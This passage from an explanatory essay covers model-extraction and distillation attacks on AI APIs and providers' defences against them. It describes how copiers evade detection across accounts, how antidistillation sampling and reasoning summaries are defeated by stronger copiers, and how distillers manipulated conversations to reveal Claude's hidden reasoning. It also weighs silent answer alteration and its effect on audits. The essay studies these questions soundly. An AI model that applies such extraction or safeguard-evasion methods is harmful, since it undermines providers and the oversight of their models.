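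Copiers therefore try to keep their accounts from looking alike. In February, Anthropic reported that Moonshot's use of several account types had made its campaign harder to recognise as one operation.

Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists the warning signs in the September advisory from NSA, CISA and FBI. The signs include round-the-clock use without normal human variation, new subscriptions that quickly reach their limit, and sudden changes in identifying metadata. The agencies also want providers, cloud companies and API marketplaces to share network addresses, query volumes and timing patterns, because a campaign spread over several services may look harmless to each one. Some honest customers show the same signs. For example, a retailer that connects its website to the customer-service company's agent might reach its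 limit on the first day and send questions all night.

A provider can detect copying from the content of queries only if the thief's queries differ from other customers'. The strings of random words that Krishna and colleagues used to copy BERT would be easy to spot. But a thief could send real support messages obtained from another firm. If these had the same mix of subjects and wording as ordinary customers' messages, no test of their content could do better than guessing, however many messages it examined. The provider would then have to rely on volume, timing and account records, which don't help against someone who buys old conversations from the provider's customers and never sends a query.

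A single request to a general-purpose model can be just as ambiguous. A request to prove a theorem, for example, could come from a mathematician or from someone collecting training data, as Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. They think providers should look for patterns across many related queries. Judging from public reports, they thought providers were mostly finding such patterns after the event.

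A provider can also refuse to answer questions on a whole subject, as Anthropic does by stopping Claude Fable 5 from answering cybersecurity questions. According to Javaheri and colleagues, this reportedly defeated an attempt to use Fable to improve a rival model's cyber abilities. But honest security specialists lose those answers too. The customer-service company couldn't do the same with refunds, because its customers pay for those answers.

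### Giving less away

Providers can return less information with each answer. Removing log-probabilities and logit bias protects the output layer, but it does little to stop a thief from making a working copy. Krishna and colleagues' classifier copies were almost as accurate when trained on labels without probabilities.

Random mistakes are also a weak defence for a simple classifier. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) proves that randomly giving some wrong yes-or-no answers increases the number of queries a thief needs by only a logarithmic factor. A thief can repeat a question and take the majority answer. If 20% of answers are wrong and each error is independent, the majority of eleven answers is wrong only about 1.2% of the time. The service could prevent this by always repeating the same wrong answer, but honest customers would get that wrong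 answer too. The September advisory suggests a related defence, differential privacy, which adds controlled noise to outputs. Help Net Security notes that stronger settings can make a model less accurate and less useful.

Hiding a model's written reasoning should do more to limit copying, since a student model learns much more from the reasoning than from the final answer. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic return summaries of the reasoning instead. Javaheri and colleagues tested how much protection this gives if the copier continues training with reinforcement learning. They trained one group of students on a teacher's full reasoning and another on approximate reasoning reconstructed from summaries. The second group did worse at first, but after reinforcement learning the two groups scored essentially the same on the harder maths tests.

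Results were similar for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. There was no full reasoning from Gemini Flash 3.6 for comparison, because Google had already closed the route used to obtain it. The student models had at most 3 billion parameters and were trained only on maths, so the experiments don't show that summaries are equally useful for training a large model or a coding agent. Summaries also reportedly keep passwords and other secrets in the hidden reasoning from reaching the user.

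### Antidistillation sampling

A provider might instead show the reasoning but make it bad to learn from. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, do this by changing how the teacher picks each token. The provider doesn't know which student a copier will train, so it uses a small model of its own, the proxy, as a stand-in. The method has four steps:

1. The provider measures the proxy's loss on a set of problems, which is high when the proxy gives the correct solutions low probability. It then calculates the gradient g, the direction in which a change to the proxy's weights θ raises the loss fastest.
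2. It makes a second proxy with weights θ + εg, where ε is a tiny number. This proxy is slightly worse at the problems.
3. Whenever the teacher is about to write a token, both proxies calculate the log-probability of every possible token x. The difference between them gives x a score.
4. The provider adds the score, multiplied by a strength λ, to the teacher's own log-probability for x. It then draws the token from the adjusted probabilities.

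The score is

Δ(x) = [log p(x; θ + εg) − log p(x; θ)] / ε

and at a temperature of 1 the teacher picks x with a probability proportional to

exp(log p_teacher(x) + λ Δ(x))

A token with a positive score would harm a student trained on it. Training on x moves the proxy's weights in the direction ∇log p(x), which changes its loss by about η g · ∇log p(x), where η is the step size. Calculating this directly would require a separate gradient for each token in the vocabulary. But g · ∇log p(x) is also the rate at which log p(x) rises when the weights move along g, and comparing the two proxies measures that rate for all tokens at once.

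In the refund example, "approved", "pending" and "denied" had probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Suppose multiplying the scores by λ gives −0.5, +0.5 and 0. The new probabilities are then 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. A student would learn less from these answers, but a customer whose refund had been approved would also be told "pending" much more often. A smaller λ would reduce both effects.

Savani and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling on maths problems, with a 7-billion-parameter teacher, a Qwen proxy and a Llama student. They compared it with raising the temperature, which also makes the answers less useful for training. Raising the temperature enough to push the student's accuracy below its level before any training reduced the teacher's accuracy to 20%. With antidistillation sampling, the teacher still got 70% of problems right. The proxy and the student came from different model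 families, so the provider doesn't need to guess the copier's model exactly.

Accuracy alone understates what customers lose, because a response can reach the correct answer and still contain text that few customers would pay for. In a published example at about 82% accuracy, the reasoning reads normally, but the text after it calls a character in the problem "Stingy Betty" for no reason. At about 71%, a solution about a painter's sales repeats the word "fiber" and includes an apology that the model is designed only to provide a kind of web request, before reaching the right total.

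### Tests against more determined copiers

Later methods fine-tune the teacher, rewrite its reasoning afterwards, or learn how to adjust its logits. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) point out that the designers of these methods tested them almost entirely against a copier who asks each question once and trains on whatever comes back. Libon's team tested antidistillation sampling against slightly more capable copiers, using the original models and 5,231 of the original problems, and only at settings where the teacher still solved at least 70% of those problems.

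Cleaning up the collected text was enough to raise the student above its untrained level at every setting, so the answers were still useful. Doubling the number of queries almost fully restored the student's accuracy at the three weakest of the five settings. An input option that some APIs offer added about 5 percentage points more. Anthropic has removed that option from its recent models.

A stronger defence makes honest customers send more queries, because they ask again when they get a wrong answer. Libon and colleagues gave the copier only as many queries per problem as an honest customer would need, and the student still recovered nearly all its lost accuracy at the stronger settings. A provider can't easily forbid this, since the copier asks no more often than customers have to.

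Javaheri and colleagues tested the same defence on students that were then trained with reinforcement learning. They used three strengths, which cut the teacher's own performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. At the first two, the student ended up almost as good as one trained on undamaged answers, and better than one trained with reinforcement learning alone. Only the strongest setting did the student lasting harm, and it made the teacher too poor to sell. Their explanation is that distillation, even on damaged reasoning, can make a student able to solve a problem in at least some of many attempts, and reinforcement learning then makes it succeed more often.

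In nearly all their comparisons, reinforcement learning alone also beat distillation alone. DeepSeek found the opposite with its 32-billion-parameter model, perhaps because its teacher, R1, was so much stronger than the student. A copier with enough computing power can use both methods, so a defence tested only against distillation may look more effective than it is.

### Anthropic's measures in autumn 2026

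On 12 October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported that new methods had cut distillers' data harvest by around 90% to 99%. The company focused on Claude's hidden reasoning.

Claude's API returns this reasoning to customers in encrypted blocks, which they send back with the next message so that Claude can use its earlier work. Distillers had been altering the conversation around these blocks to make Claude reveal what was in them. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the API now rejects a block if the preceding messages, instructions or tools have changed. This check applies to all accounts on the newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and to accounts created since 31 August on four other models. On some models, a block also works only for the account that created it or one linked to it, so banned distillers can't easily use their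 collected blocks from another account.

Honest developers also have to adapt. Many programs shorten old messages or change tools partway through a conversation, which now causes an error. The developer can avoid the error by dropping the reasoning, but Claude may then write many more tokens, which the developer pays for. Anthropic has added its own features for shortening conversations and changing tools.

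A second measure is a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning. Anthropic hasn't published the classifier's error rate at each stage, but its jailbreak classifiers use a similar design. Their first stage takes little compute and checks every exchange, then passes only the suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate stage. If the first stage wrongly flagged 5% of honest requests and the second wrongly confirmed 2% of those, the service would block 0.1% of honest requests.

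The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes the third group of measures as account bans, usage caps and charges for blocked requests. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that some bans come within two hours of a campaign's start, and that the charges began on 24 September. The charges apply only where Anthropic estimates a filter's error rate to be below 0.1%. They make repeated probing expensive, but customers whose requests are blocked by mistake also pay.

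According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Anthropic said that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts, and that its safety system's false positive rate was less than 0.1%. Nobody has audited these figures, which Anthropic measured itself and only on its own platform. Distillers may have moved to other providers or bought conversations from resellers. Anthropic also can't count extraction it doesn't recognise.

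Even a 99% cut can leave a useful amount of training data. If DeepSeek had lost 99% of the 804,745 samples it used to train its smaller models, it would still have had about 8,000, and 1,000 were enough to train s1. The 99% figure covers reasoning tokens, while Javaheri and colleagues' student models learned from summaries and final answers. The figure is good evidence that Anthropic made one kind of data harder to get, but it doesn't measure how much worse the resulting copies are.

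At this false positive rate, a provider that receives one million legitimate requests a day could wrongly block up to 1,000 of them. A coding agent that sends 50 requests to finish a task would have up to a 5% chance of at least one wrongful block if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, because people who study how models reason are likely to send more requests that resemble extraction, and so would be wrongly blocked more often.

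Deterring distillers also raises the share of blocked requests that are legitimate. Suppose distillers send 10,000 requests a day on top of the million legitimate ones, and the filter blocks 90% of the distillers' requests along with 1,000 legitimate ones. If the distillers cut back to 1,000 requests a day, the filter blocks 900 of them and still blocks up to 1,000 legitimate ones, so more than half of the blocked requests could be legitimate.

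Anthropic also said it had turned away revenue from trillions of tokens. At the price used earlier, $20 per million output tokens, each trillion would be worth $20 million, though the actual amount depends on how many were cheaper input tokens.

### Changing answers without notice

In their September advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI go beyond blocking and tell American providers to "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers, to make the collected data less useful. According to Help Net Security, for suspected distillers a provider can reduce the depth of reasoning, vary the style, reach correct information by different routes, or switch them to a weaker model without telling them; for confirmed distillers, it can alter the answers without notice.

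Keeping a countermeasure secret is useful because a distiller who gets an error message can change accounts or rephrase the question until the message stops. The agencies report that the accused companies switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks them, but also that these companies check the quality of what they collect to detect countermeasures. A careful distiller might therefore notice a secret countermeasure sooner than a small business that trusts the service.

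A wrongly suspected customer has no reason to appeal, because nobody has told him that anything happened. If a provider with 100,000 business customers wrongly suspected 0.1% of them, 100 would pay for a model they weren't getting. Some might pass on mistakes in the answers they received to their own customers.

Researchers face a greater risk because a large evaluation can resemble distillation. A script sends thousands of systematic questions, often from a new account and through the night. If the provider switched the account to a weaker model without notice, the researcher would publish results for the wrong model. The advisory says that safety researchers and outside evaluators should hear about changes to a model, but this doesn't protect researchers the provider doesn't know about, such as a student with an ordinary account.

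Anthropic had already tried silent restrictions for another purpose. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it secretly limited the model's help with developing advanced language models. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* objected that this work cannot be clearly separated from other AI research, including safety research, and that Anthropic's filters had often flagged harmless requests before. It added that Anthropic did tell users when it restricted requests because it suspected distillation.

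Anthropic soon apologised, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company explained that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them, while it could introduce invisible ones quickly and aim them more narrowly. But it called invisible safeguards "the wrong tradeoff", and flagged requests now switch visibly to another model, Opus 4.8. The case for secrecy is stronger against confirmed distillers, because they are trying to defeat the safeguard. The same objection as in June applies to using it on people who are only suspected.

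Providers may already be using some unannounced changes to limit copying. Libon and colleagues cite an analysis of leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. According to that analysis, the service could add fake tool descriptions to the model's hidden instructions without telling the user.

### Secrecy and auditing

Every measure that makes answers less informative also weakens tests of where they came from. Without log-probabilities, a customer can't check the signature in a model's logits. If the provider alters the wording, the answers may not match those of a trusted copy even when the model is the right one. A customer who finds a mismatch therefore can't tell whether the provider switched to a weaker model or was only guarding against copying. In Modarres and colleagues' experiment, paraphrasing the answers and removing their formatting made the model's family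 harder to recognise. These changes would hinder a rival trying to find out which base model the customer-service company used, and equally a customer trying to check the company's claims.

A thief who sells a copy can use the same measures to disguise it. If he offers only text, hides the log-probabilities and paraphrases every reply, the original's owner has less evidence for tracing the copy. If every provider took these measures, copies would be harder to find.

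Caps on the number of answers interfere less with audits, because most audits need fewer queries than copying does. The tests described earlier for recognising a known version, checking an advertised model or detecting derivation mostly need about 1,000 queries or fewer, while Krishna and colleagues' copies took from several thousand to several hundred thousand. A monthly cap of a few thousand queries would therefore allow these tests while slowing many copiers, as long as the provider could link the copiers' accounts. But it would hinder an owner searching for a watermark in a suspect model's replies, which took Sander and colleagues about 10,000 queries.

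A provider could also let auditors ask only questions that reveal little about the model beyond what the audit needs. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) does this for auditors who check whether a model treats groups of people equally. In one example, the auditor starts with 1,000 possible models, and the audit's answers remove about 5.6 bits of uncertainty, leaving about 20 candidates. The paper also proves that finding a small set of these questions that would identify the model exactly is NP-complete, so no known method solves every such problem quickly. This result doesn't rule out an approximate copy, and a customer can't use a fairness audit to find out which model answered.

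A provider could also give log-probabilities and unaltered answers only to verified auditors. But it would then know which requests came from auditors, and could serve them the advertised model and everyone else a cheaper one. To rule that out, auditors would have to test the service through ordinary accounts, where their queries might look like attempts to distill the model.
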